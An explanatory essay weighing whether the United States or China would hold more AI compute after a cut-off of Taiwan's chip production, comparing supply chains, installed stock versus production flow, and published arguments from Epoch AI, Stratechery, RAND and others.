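# Whether the US or China would have more AI compute if Taiwan's chip supply were cut off

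## What Taiwan makes and what a cut-off would stop

AI chips are processors built for the large volumes of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. American companies design most of them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a company in Taiwan, manufactures almost all of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

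A cut-off here means the loss of all chips made or packaged in Taiwan, whatever the cause. China claims Taiwan as its own territory, and a war or a blockade could stop the island's exports, as could a severe earthquake. Both the United States and China would then have less compute (the capacity of AI chips to train and run AI models) than they had planned for. Which would have more is harder to say, partly because people who disagree about it are often measuring different things.

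### From design to data centre

Nvidia's engineers use specialised software to design Blackwell, the company's flagship chip of 2025. The three largest vendors of that software hold 74% of the market, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of how concentrated each layer of the AI supply chain is. Nvidia then sends the design to a manufacturer. Google works through Broadcom, another American firm, which handles the physical design of Google's chips and places the orders with TSMC, as Epoch AI describes. Taiwan plays a small part in chip design, and a cut-off would leave the designs intact.

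The design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. The foundry prints many copies of the processor onto a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into individual pieces called dies. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites OECD figures showing that the work can take more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Much of what the foundry needs comes from abroad. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the scanners that print the finest patterns, American and Japanese firms supply most of the other machines, and Japan is a leading source of blank wafers and light-sensitive chemicals. The printing happens mostly in Taiwan. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names two foundries, TSMC and South Korea's Samsung, but Epoch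 AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* lists only TSMC as the source of the processor wafers for leading AI chips.

A processor die needs fast memory beside it. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make essentially all of it, mainly in South Korea. HBM is the one major component of a Blackwell for which Taiwan is not the main source.

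The processor and memory then have to be joined, a step called advanced packaging. A single die can't be larger than about 850 square millimetres, so Nvidia puts two in each Blackwell, along with eight stacks of HBM, according to Epoch AI's study of Huawei's chips. The dies and memory sit on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon with copper wiring that carries data between them. Leading AI chips rely on TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), and Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of such advanced packaging at about 90%. So even the Korean memory mostly has to go through TSMC before an American data centre can use it.

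The last step is assembly into servers and racks. Nvidia's contractors include Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron, both Taiwanese companies, and Fabrinet. A company's nationality is a poor guide to where it does the work. Nvidia describes its supply chain as concentrated mainly in Asia and expanding into the United States and Latin America, but this doesn't show how much assembly takes place in Taiwan. Nvidia estimates in its *Segment Information* for fiscal year 2026 that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan ultimately came from buyers in the United States and Europe.

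China's AI chips come from a partly separate supply chain. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, sold the Ascend 910C as its best AI chip in 2025, and a teardown found that it contained dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had got around American export controls in 2024 by buying roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up the last of its foreign stockpile during 2026. Its newer Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry. A cut-off in 2026 or later would therefore reduce the US chip supply much more than China's.

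### Why the published shares run from 62% to 92%

The most commonly quoted figure for Taiwan's share of advanced chips is 92%. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, takes it from a November 2023 working paper by Lin Jones and colleagues for the US International Trade Commission. The figure refers to manufacturing capacity for "the most complex logic chips", which process data rather than store it as memory chips do. Akimitsu repeats the 92% in a table of 2025 market figures but credits it to research from 2021. Bloomberg Economics, in a February 2026 study of conflict over Taiwan, puts Taiwan's share of capacity for "cutting-edge" logic chips at 62%, using 2024 data.

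The age of the figures probably explains some of the thirty-point gap. ITIF puts the American share of this capacity at zero in 2022, and both the United States and China have since been adding factories. The definition of "advanced" also matters. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing with a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer and denser process. SMIC can mass-produce chips in roughly the 7-nanometre class, so China has some advanced capacity if the definition includes 7 nanometres, but none if it stops at 3. Taiwan's share rises as the definition narrows towards the chips that only TSMC makes well.

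Several other percentages circulate in the same debate, and they measure different things again.

| Share | What it is a share of | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | All semiconductors made worldwide | ITIF |
| 31% | World capacity for less advanced chips, 2024 | Bloomberg Economics |
| 44.2% | US imports of logic chips | ITIF |
| 62% | World capacity for cutting-edge logic chips, 2024 | Bloomberg Economics |
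| 70% | World foundry revenue (TSMC as a company) | Bloomberg Economics |
| About 90% | CoWoS packaging (TSMC as a company) | Akimitsu |
| 92% | World capacity for the most complex logic chips, in sources from 2021 and 2023 | ITIF, Akimitsu |

None of the logic figures quite measures the loss of AI compute, because most advanced logic goes into phones, computers and other products. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. An AI chip needs all of these inputs, so the scarcest one limits output. If Bloomberg Economics is right, 38% of cutting-edge logic capacity lies outside Taiwan, which on paper is more than AI chip designers use. But if TSMC does 90% of the packaging in Taiwan, a cut-off would leave only about 10% of packaging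 capacity, and output of finished AI chips could not exceed that share until someone built more capacity or found a substitute. Dies made elsewhere but sent to Taiwan for packaging would also count as lost. The 62% figure therefore understates the initial loss of AI chips, perhaps by a lot. "Over 90%" is closer, though more because of packaging than because of the old logic figure.

### Counting compute

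Counting chips would be misleading, because one chip may do many times the work of another. Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses a chip's rated performance as a number of Nvidia H100s, the chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The rating is the number of calculations per second that a chip can do on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI work. An H100 manages 1,979 trillion, so

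H100-equivalents per chip = the chip's 8-bit rating in trillions per second ÷ 1,979.

Huawei's Ascend 950DT has a rating of about 1,000 trillion, or roughly half an H100-equivalent. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about four times as many AI chips of all types as Huawei in 2026 (5.9 million versus 1.5 million), and about 26 times as much compute (23 million H100-equivalents versus 880,000).

H100-equivalents leave out memory, the connections between chips and the quality of the software. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips fall further short of their rating in practice than Nvidia's do, mainly because of software. The unit may also overstate the value of old chips relative to new ones, which matters if a country has to rely on old chips for years. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

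### Stock and flow

A cut-off would have no direct effect on a country's installed stock, meaning the AI chips it already holds and can run, so chips already running in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would keep working. It would stop the part of the production flow that comes through Taiwan. The production flow is the AI compute a country can add each year from factories still open to it. Chips that had already left the island would still reach their data centres, which would soften the effect in the first weeks.

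A year without deliveries would matter more for AI chips than for most machinery because annual deliveries are so large compared with the existing stock. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the world had accumulated more than 15 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2026. Nvidia alone is expected to produce about one and a half times that in 2026. Epoch AI finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace had held steady, about 60% of all the AI compute ever sold would be less than a year old.

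If a country's stock of AI compute was growing 2.5-fold a year and its supply of new chips stopped, after one year it would have 40% of the compute it had expected, and after two years 16%. These figures don't account for chips wearing out. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years, so without replacements the stock would also shrink, slowly at first because so many of the chips are new.

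### Blockade, destruction and capture

How long the flow stays off, and who gets it back, depends on what happens to the factories.

A blockade would leave the factories intact but stop their output from leaving. In a Bloomberg Economics scenario, China declares a new customs authority with the right to inspect every shipment to and from the island, and world output of phones and other advanced electronics falls by 60%. That figure follows from Taiwan's share of cutting-edge chips. The fall would be steeper for AI chips because they also depend on Taiwan for packaging. The factories might have to stop production, since they need imported chemicals, spare parts and fuel. Still, this is the most reversible kind of cut-off. If shipping resumed after three months, finished chips would leave the warehouses, the lines could restart, and the US and China would resume roughly where they stopped.

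A war could destroy Taiwan's chip factories even if neither side meant to. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to its industrial centres, and Bloomberg Economics judges that damage to chip factories may be unavoidable even with precise strikes. Cyberattacks or severed cables could also cut off the factories' utilities, and engineers may not want to come to work during a siege. Production would not recover quickly after a ceasefire. ITIF puts the cost of a single advanced factory at about $30 billion, and the world would have to build replacements during a chip shortage. China would also lose access to Taiwanese chips, but its access is already more limited.

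If Chinese forces captured the factories intact and could run them, output that had gone mostly to American customers could go to Chinese ones. No other kind of cut-off offers China a comparable gain. It is doubtful that captured factories could run at all, because they depend on foreign machines, parts and service engineers. If they could not, capture would affect compute in much the same way as destruction.

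A real war could move from blockade to bombardment to occupation, so these scenarios are better read as endpoints than as forecasts. In Bloomberg Economics' war scenario, which combines several of them with a halt to Chinese chip exports, advanced electronics output outside China falls 75%.

### What "more compute" can mean

The question is which country would have more working AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents, on a given date after a cut-off, and by what factor. The answer depends heavily on the date. On the first day, each country would have the chips it held the day before. After some years, the answer would depend on what each can still make and how fast its old chips fail.

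The question of which side would have more AI compute is often confused with how much each would lose compared with what it would otherwise have had. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an October 2026 report that finds China 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would cost China 11% of its GDP in the first year and the United States 6.6%. Both estimates cover damage to whole economies, including cars, phones and machine tools. A country could suffer more economic damage and still lose a smaller share of its AI compute if it made more of its AI chips at home.

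The country that loses the larger share of its compute in a cut-off can still have more than its rival, as some invented numbers show. Country A holds 70 units of compute and adds 100 a year, all of it through Taiwan. Country B holds 10 and adds 6 a year, of which it makes 4 at home. If no chips wear out and A builds no new factories, a year after the cut-off A has 70 units instead of 170, a loss of 59%, while B has 14 instead of 16, a loss of about 13%. After five years A still leads, but by 70 to 30 instead of 570 to 40, so the cut-off has improved B's position relative to A.

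The crossover, the date at which B's stock would pass A's, depends mainly on how fast B's home production grows. If production stays at 4 units a year, B catches up with A after fifteen years. If it starts at 4 and doubles every year, B catches up at the end of the fourth year.

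## The case that China would come out ahead

The argument that a cut-off would favour China starts with where each country gets its new chips. American companies lead in compute because they buy far more AI chips each year than Chinese companies can, and nearly all of those chips pass through Taiwan. US export controls have cut Chinese companies off from one foreign source after another and pushed China to build its own supply. If Taiwan's factories stopped, the United States would lose most of its new compute, while China would lose a smaller part of a smaller supply. Chinese factories would keep adding chips as American data centres aged, and after enough years China would have more compute.

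Most of this is right. The weak point is the last step, which people who make the argument tend to pass over quickly.

### How far China has already left Taiwan

In September 2025 China barred its major technology companies from buying Nvidia chips. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, took the ban as a sign of confidence. Ng's *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* (2025) cites as evidence DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a model trained on 1,000 Huawei Ascend chips, and Huawei's CloudMatrix, which links 384 of the company's chips to compete with an Nvidia system of 72 stronger ones. Ng warned that the United States would be much more exposed if China freed itself from Taiwanese manufacturing significantly faster than the United States did.

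Fourteen months later, China had still not ended its reliance on TSMC. Until 19 November 2026, TSMC could check a Chinese design's computing power and make the chip if it fell outside the US controls. New Commerce Department rules ended that arrangement and presume that advanced chips from the affected Chinese customers need a licence. TSMC then stopped those customers' unlicensed orders at 16 nanometres and below, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). The customers can generally still order older 28- and 40-nanometre chips, but only without HBM or advanced packaging, so they cannot get a competitive AI chip this way. One source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had been able to use TSMC's 7-nanometre process right up to the change.

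In early December, China's largest internet companies, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, were shifting some of the money they had set aside for Nvidia products in 2027 to Chinese suppliers, four people told Reuters (AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026). They were doing so because of new US restrictions, which suggests that they too would have bought more from Nvidia if they could.

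So China would lose less than the United States in a cut-off, and the November rules have widened the difference. But a country can become less dependent on Taiwan either by building its own factories, which gives it more chips, or by losing access to Taiwan's, which leaves it with fewer. The November rules reduced China's dependence in the second way, by cutting off in peacetime some of the supply that Chinese designers would have lost in a blockade. The rules may also push China to build factories faster, but until those factories produce chips, China is less exposed mainly because it has less compute.

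### The claim of a decisive advantage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes this case furthest. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper. It covers deterrence between rival states, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, and national competitiveness, with about a page on the Taiwan argument. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think chips may come to define national power, because a country with enough of them could run AI agents in place of a skilled workforce.

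They argue that an invasion of Taiwan would set back AI in the West far more than in China. An invasion could reverse the West's lead in chips, give China "a decisive advantage in AI capabilities" and perhaps make it the world's only great power. They add that a blockade might also end the West's advantage.

They offer three pieces of evidence. The first is that the world depends on a single source, Taiwan, for high-end AI chips. This is nearly true of finished chips, because of packaging. The second is that many analysts see a "double-digit probability" of an invasion within ten years. They cite no source for this, and it bears on how likely a cut-off is, not on who would lead after one.

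Finally, Hendrycks and colleagues write that China's yearly spending on chip manufacturing is equivalent to a US CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. They cite a Reuters report on a single $47.5 billion fund, the third that China had set up for the industry. That fund is roughly comparable in size to the CHIPS Act, but it doesn't show that China spends as much every year. Spending also doesn't show how many working AI chips the factories produce.

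A bigger problem is that the meaning of "advantage" shifts during the argument. In a caption, they write that an invasion would remove the West's access to new AI chips, which is a claim about production flow. They also claim that the West would suffer more damage, which is about relative loss. A decisive advantage in capabilities requires China to end up ahead in both chips and what its AI systems can do. The evidence supports the claims about flow and loss fairly well, but their discussion of Taiwan contains no chip counts or growth rates to support the conclusion that China would end up ahead.

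### Whether China would have a reason to destroy TSMC

In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025), Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery focuses more on whether the rivalry over AI makes a cut-off more likely than on who would lead after one. He argues that while China needed TSMC's chips, it had a strong reason to leave Taiwan alone, since a war would probably wreck the factories. American restrictions weakened that reason, beginning with the 2018 action against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE and then the 2020 ban on Huawei's use of TSMC. Over the same years, the American AI industry came to depend completely on TSMC.

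China also used to have a reason to wait, because its military and industrial position improves each year relative to that of the United States. But if the United States were close to AI that mattered on the battlefield, and China could not get the chips to match it, waiting would leave China weaker. Thompson concludes that the prudent course would then be to move sooner.

Thompson put it more bluntly a year later in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* (2026), after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson argues that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, depends on facilities in Taiwan that Chinese missiles could destroy without an invasion. If only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, he writes, China's best strategy would be to take TSMC "off of the board".

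This argument rests on a much weaker assumption than the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*. China would only have to believe that a strike could keep the United States from building an insurmountable lead. It could think the strike worthwhile even if it still trailed the United States in compute by a wide margin after the cut-off.

Thompson's remedy is to make China depend on Taiwan again. The United States would let Huawei and other Chinese companies order chips from TSMC, and would sell China Nvidia's best products. It would also close the loopholes in its ban on chipmaking equipment, so that SMIC could not replace TSMC. It would subsidise American factories for older kinds of chips, and steer orders to Intel, the American chipmaker, to create a domestic alternative to TSMC for AI chips. Thompson concedes that this would free China to advance in AI, and calls parts of the plan distasteful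 and even dangerous.

The plan would give China more installed compute on the day of a cut-off, but China would produce less new compute afterwards. That would be a bad trade for the United States if the cut-off lasted six months and possibly a good one if it lasted ten years.

Neither government seems willing to try Thompson's plan in full. Washington moved to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026, which Thompson welcomed, but the November rules made it harder for Chinese designers to use TSMC. In July, Shilov (2026) reported in *China is considering export controls on AI technologies* that China's commerce ministry had considered barring local companies from using foreign foundries. By October, Beijing's proposed technology export rules covered chip design and large computing clusters, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation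 models, advanced agents* (2026). Thompson is probably right that Chinese companies would choose TSMC if they were free to, since some kept using it for so long, but the plan depends on whether Beijing will let them.

For decades many people thought that Taiwan's chip factories protected it as a "silicon shield", because nobody would want to lose them. In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, an essay in the law and national security publication Lawfare, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue that export controls are undoing this protection. They doubt that the United States can achieve any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Cutting off the supply would achieve less once the American factories were ready, so if China ever meant to do it to gain an advantage in AI, it would have a reason to act before then.

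Several political dates fall in the same years. Xi Jinping has ordered the Chinese military to be ready by 2027 to invade Taiwan, the Communist Party holds a congress late that year, and both Taiwan and the United States elect presidents in 2028. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to matter more than AI in any decision over Taiwan, but they list reasons for Xi to wait, including a fragile economy and doubts about the military after its corruption scandals. Beijing may also think that American talk of human-level AI is hype, in which case AI would give it no deadline for acting.

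### The reply that Beijing's aims are older than AI

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026), Sherry Hsiao rejects much of this account of China's motives. China's leaders regarded Taiwan as part of their project of national rejuvenation long before large language models became widely known. Xi has tied his personal legacy to bringing the island under Communist Party rule, and would want it whether or not it brought economic benefit. Hsiao also points to the proposal to keep Chinese companies out of foreign foundries. If Xi wanted Taiwan for its chip factories, it would be odd to make China's AI industry do without them.

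That is a good argument against the idea that China would invade to capture TSMC, but a much weaker one against Thompson's worry that China would destroy it, because a country planning to do that would first want to stop relying on TSMC. The foundry proposal fits both readings, so we can't use it to decide which is right.

Hsiao's older point is a more serious objection, and it applies to Thompson's remedy. If Beijing's interest in Taiwan doesn't depend on economic benefit, access to TSMC is a weak reason for it to hold back, and the United States might strengthen Chinese AI and get little safety in return. Dependence on TSMC could still affect the timing of an attack, even if it didn't change Beijing's aim.

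There is no disagreement about American exposure. Hsiao thinks the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing, and notes that Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 supply-chain partners on the island. Donald Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029, but Hsiao doubts that Taiwanese investment in American factories will make much difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage, partly because of shortages of labour and water. One can therefore reject the whole account of China's motives and still accept that a cut-off would hurt the United States more.

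### From losing more to having less

What remains is the step from "the United States would lose more" to "China would have more". Leaving aside chips that wear out, China's stock passes the American one when

China's production since the cut-off − US production since the cut-off > US stock at the cut-off − China's stock at the cut-off.

The chips that Taiwan would have delivered to the United States appear nowhere in this inequality. That loss could be one million H100-equivalents or a hundred million, and the crossover would come on the same day. What the cut-off does for China is to stop the gap on the right-hand side from growing through further deliveries from Taiwan. China still has to close the gap that exists, and it has to do so with its own factories. (Wear helps it somewhat, because if both countries' chips fail at the same rate, the country with more chips loses more of them.)

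Whether it can do so depends heavily on what the United States builds in the meantime. In the previous section's invented example, country A holds 70 units of compute, while country B holds 10, makes 4 in the first year, and doubles its output every year. If A builds nothing, B catches up after four years. Suppose instead that A opens its own factories in the third year and also doubles their output every year.

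| End of year | B's stock | A's stock if its factories first make 10 | A's stock if its factories first make 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38 | 80 | 90 |
| 4 | 70 | 100 | 130 |
| 5 | 134 | 140 | 210 |
| 6 | 262 | 220 | 370 |

If A's factories make 10 units in their first year, B overtakes A in the sixth year. If they make 20, B never overtakes A, however long the doubling goes on. In all these cases, A has lost far more than B.

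China would come out ahead only if its own production grew fast. Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. Thompson, who takes Chinese chipmaking seriously, doubts that SMIC can advance beyond its 7-nanometre process until a Chinese supplier develops the kind of scanner that only ASML makes. Faster memory and more data centres could make up for some of this disadvantage.

The US would also be slow to replace Taiwan's chips. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, whom Thompson quotes, says that a new factory takes two to three years to build, and a chip designer can need years to get a product working on another company's process. This delay supports the case for China, but only for a few years. Thompson has also written that Intel is only a few years behind TSMC. If so, the US might still be able to replace the lost supply eventually.

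Finally, the cut-off has to last until Chinese factories have closed the gap, and the contest over AI has to remain open until then. These conditions are hard to reconcile with the reasons for thinking that China would act at all. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick connect the danger to predictions that AI will match humans across most tasks within a few years. If those predictions are right and the United States starts with the larger stock, it may well still have more compute when that AI arrives. If that AI arrives a decade later than predicted, China has time to catch up, but the United States also has time to build factories, and Beijing has less reason to hurry. Thompson's argument still holds, because a strike that only delayed an American monopoly might be enough for Beijing. The decisive advantage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe requires a timeline between these two, long enough for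 Chinese factories to close the gap but too short for American ones to keep it open.

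## The case that the United States would keep its lead, and the case for doubt

The case for the United States starts with how much more AI compute it would already have than China when the supply was cut off. Using customs records, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that about 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND, put the ratio at roughly ten to one. RAND compares AI systems to remote employees, in that a country with more compute can put more of them to work.

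The American lead could last a few years or more than a decade, depending mostly on how fast Chinese factories grow. If Epoch AI's estimates of each country's share of AI compute hold for the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that existed at the start of 2026, the United States had about 10.8 million and China about 1.5 million. Huawei should produce about 880,000 in 2026. With no American production, it would need more than ten years to close the gap at that pace, but would close it in the fourth year if it doubled its output every year. Other Chinese designers would shorten both times, but the gap would be wider if the cut-off came later, because the United States is still adding far more chips than China.

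### China's foreign suppliers

An early version of the argument went further and held that invading Taiwan would make China fall behind even if the invasion succeeded. Without a war, China could hope to match the United States and its allies by buying chips from Taiwan as everyone else did. A war would probably wreck the factories or cut them off from foreign chemicals and parts. The United States and its allies make nearly all the machines and supplies that chip factories need, so they could rebuild the factories elsewhere. China could not, because it was about ten years behind in most of these technologies.

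The premise about buying from Taiwan is out of date. US export controls began to cut China off from the best chips in October 2022, and the November 2026 rules cut off much of its remaining access, so China now has less to lose. The argument also compares China after a war with China at peace, so it doesn't show whether China would have more compute than the United States. The point about machines is less out of date, since Chinese chipmakers still lack the scanners that only ASML makes. But rebuilding would be slow even for the countries that make the machines, because new capacity takes years to build. Chip production was already limiting how fast American companies could add compute in May 2026, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS.

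China still gets compute from abroad in several ways, and a war would probably close most of them. Legal sales of Nvidia chips would stop. Smuggling supplied about a third of China's compute through 2025, on Epoch AI's median estimate, and it would shrink, if only because the smuggled chips also come from TSMC. Some of them may also pass through Taiwan. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, August 25, 2026* (2026) reports that prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung announced indictments that month of nine people for smuggling servers with high-end Nvidia chips to China.

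Chinese companies also use computing power outside China. Epoch AI estimates that they held about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips and offshore computing, according to a newspaper report quoted in *Weekly*, a post in the newsletter Chip Briefing. The US government could cut off much of the offshore computing by ordering American cloud companies to close Chinese companies' accounts.

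The chips already running in China would keep running, but the country would get little new compute beyond what its own factories produce, and those factories need foreign parts too. Epoch AI thinks that without foreign memory, Huawei's output of AI compute could fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% by 2028.

### Counting Taiwan as American

A problem with much of the evidence for an American lead, including Epoch AI's comparison with Nvidia, is that it counts Taiwan's factories on the American side. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, written by a group of AI forecasters, argues that the contest comes down to compute. It places TSMC within the American sphere of influence because the company depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview about why Huawei can't catch Nvidia, Chris McGuire likewise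 describes two separate production systems. The American one does its design largely in the United States and its manufacturing largely in Taiwan.

Forecasting Huawei's production as a share of Nvidia's is sensible in peacetime, but such a forecast would no longer apply after a cut-off, because Nvidia would lose most of its output and Huawei much less. American influence over chipmaking equipment could still keep China from running captured factories and slow SMIC's growth, though it would not give American data centres any chips until someone had used the equipment to build new factories.

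RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, a report on a tabletop exercise, is more pessimistic about the American position. It concludes that Taiwan's dominance gives China "a potential asymmetric advantage", and that whether China took control of Taiwan peacefully or by force, the United States would generally have no good options unless it had already invested in factories elsewhere. The exercise dealt with the American economy and national security, so it supports doubts about future chip supply but does not contradict the figures on existing stock.

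### The estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed

An October 2026 estimate from Epoch AI appears to favour the United States. In *China is more exposed to semiconductor supply-chain disruptions than the US*, Daniel Carey estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. He traces chips through input-output tables to model a Taiwan shock and a decoupling, or severing of supply chains. This method measures economic exposure rather than AI compute, and the two can differ greatly.

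An input-output table records the value of what each industry buys from every other industry. International tables cover many countries, so they show how much Chinese electronics makers spend on Taiwanese components. Older tables put chips in the same category as computers and other electronics. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* (Haramboure, Lalanne and colleagues, 2023) uses new OECD tables that separate the chip industry from the rest, which lets researchers trace chips into cars and telephones.

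The first step is to find all the chips in a product, including those inside its components. Suppose phone makers spend $20 on chips for every $100 of phones they produce. They also spend $30 on circuit boards, and every $100 of circuit boards contains $40 of chips, which adds another $12. So $100 of phones contains $32 of chips. A full calculation does this for every industry and every layer of suppliers. If the matrix A holds each industry's direct purchases per dollar of output, the total is

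I + A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹.

Here I is the identity matrix, which represents the product itself. A represents what the product's maker buys, A² represents what the maker's suppliers buy, and so on.

The modeller then removes the Taiwanese chips. If Taiwan makes half of the chips in this example, $100 of phones contains $16 of Taiwanese chips. The modeller must judge how much output disappears with them. The modeller could count only the $16. But nobody can sell a phone without its processor, so losing half of the chips might stop half of the production, a loss of $50. Bloomberg Economics' blockade scenario is close to this harsher assumption. Stockpiles and substitutes would reduce the loss.

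The last step is to add up the losses across industries and compare the total with GDP. Suppose two countries have equal GDP, but one makes $270 billion of phones a year and the other $100 billion. If both use the same components, the first is 2.7 times as exposed. In the simplest version of the model, this ratio stays the same whether Taiwan loses a tenth of its output or all of it, so it doesn't measure how bad the shock would be.

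A country that makes a lot of electronics will therefore look very exposed. China is the world's largest exporter of information and communications goods, according to a study of a Taiwan conflict by the research firm Rhodium Group. This probably explains much of the difference in apparent exposure between China and the United States.

American AI data centres may hardly appear in such a calculation, because national accounts record a cloud company's server purchases as investment rather than as an input to its production. The country that makes $100 billion of phones could own every AI data centre in the world without increasing its measured exposure. A modeller could instead count the chips in everything a country buys, including investment. That would include AI servers, but the total would still be in dollars and would mix them with phones, cars and washing machines.

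The statistics can also be out of date. Bloomberg Economics' *Xi, Biden and the $10 trillion cost of war over Taiwan*, an earlier study of the same kind, used OECD data for 2018, four years before Nvidia began shipping the H100. The statistics also miss much of what Nvidia earns. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) shows that GDP leaves out value that American firms create by designing AI chips that are made and sold abroad. Epoch AI raises this as a problem for measuring growth, but it could also affect measures of exposure. A cut-off would destroy much of that income, and the loss would not appear in accounts that had never included it.

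The ranking can change with the part of the supply chain researchers study. The University of Virginia's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis*, which maps trade in the materials behind microelectronics, finds that China generally depends less on its suppliers than the United States does. It finds the United States especially exposed to exporters of processed inputs, including China. This doesn't contradict Carey's result, because a country can be well supplied with materials and still need many foreign chips for its electronics factories.

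We therefore can't infer from the figure of 2.7 who would have more AI compute. For AI chips alone, the order is probably reversed, because China already depends less on Taiwan for them. Economic damage could still affect compute indirectly. A deep recession would leave China with less money for chip factories, and a shortage of ordinary chips could delay AI servers, which need them for power and networking. But a government can protect a favoured industry in a crisis, and Beijing would have good reason to protect this one.

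### An undecided view

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses AI compute directly but doesn't predict which country would have more. Its main point is that China and the United States could fight over Taiwan before either government takes human-level AI seriously. Most AI forecasts ignore this possibility or assume that a war would be about AI. The post cites a prediction market that put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at around 37%.

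The author is confident that a war would slow AI down everywhere, but much less sure which country would lead afterward. The United States relies heavily on Taiwan, but it might keep a good part of its lead because China depends on Taiwan too, and Washington would almost certainly end chip sales to China and crack down on smuggling. The United States would also have TSMC's factory in Arizona and whatever Intel could make. Conquering Taiwan would probably not give China much, since TSMC's advantage depends partly on its engineers' knowledge, and China would have trouble getting them to cooperate.

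On the other side, the author thinks a war would disrupt Chinese chip production less than Taiwanese production. A US naval blockade would hamper Chinese factories, but stopping them would probably require bombing them. If the war isn't mainly about AI, the author thinks there is a good chance that the Chinese factories survive. Taiwan's factories might also survive, and China might negotiate better access to them in a settlement.

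The post concludes that the balance depends on how quickly American production grows compared with Chinese production, and calls for someone to model it properly. This seems right, and growth rates are a better guide than any ratio of economic exposure, but starting levels matter too. If Chinese output starts very small, it can grow faster than American output for years while the gap between the two countries' stocks of compute keeps widening.

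### What the disagreement comes down to

Everyone in this debate accepts that the United States has more AI chips than China, but they disagree about how much that lead would matter once deliveries stopped. The lead is large whether the ratio is seven to one or ten to one, but smuggled chips and computing rented abroad make China's total uncertain, and the American lead would shrink as chips failed. The American position is stronger if AI chips last six years than if they last three.

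There is less agreement about what the United States could make without Taiwan. The LessWrong post treats Arizona and Intel as a real source of supply. Andrew Ng was more doubtful in *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, welcoming the first working factory in Arizona but listing problems with training, permits and suppliers. Processors made there would still need packaging and memory, and the factories need materials, some of them from China, the likely enemy. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials American chipmakers use and has about 90% of the rare earths required to make chips.

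Chinese production is the largest unknown. Its growth depends on how many good processors SMIC can make with the machines it has, and on whether China can produce enough high-bandwidth memory to go with them.

Any forecast based on factories could be wrong if the war spread. If the fighting stayed around Taiwan, both Chinese and American factories would keep running. The LessWrong post also considers a war in which China disables American factories, perhaps by cyberattack, and the United States retaliates against Chinese ones. Neither country would then be making chips, and the United States might stay ahead because it had more chips to begin with. A war that reached South Korea could disrupt American production, because American factories need Korean memory too.

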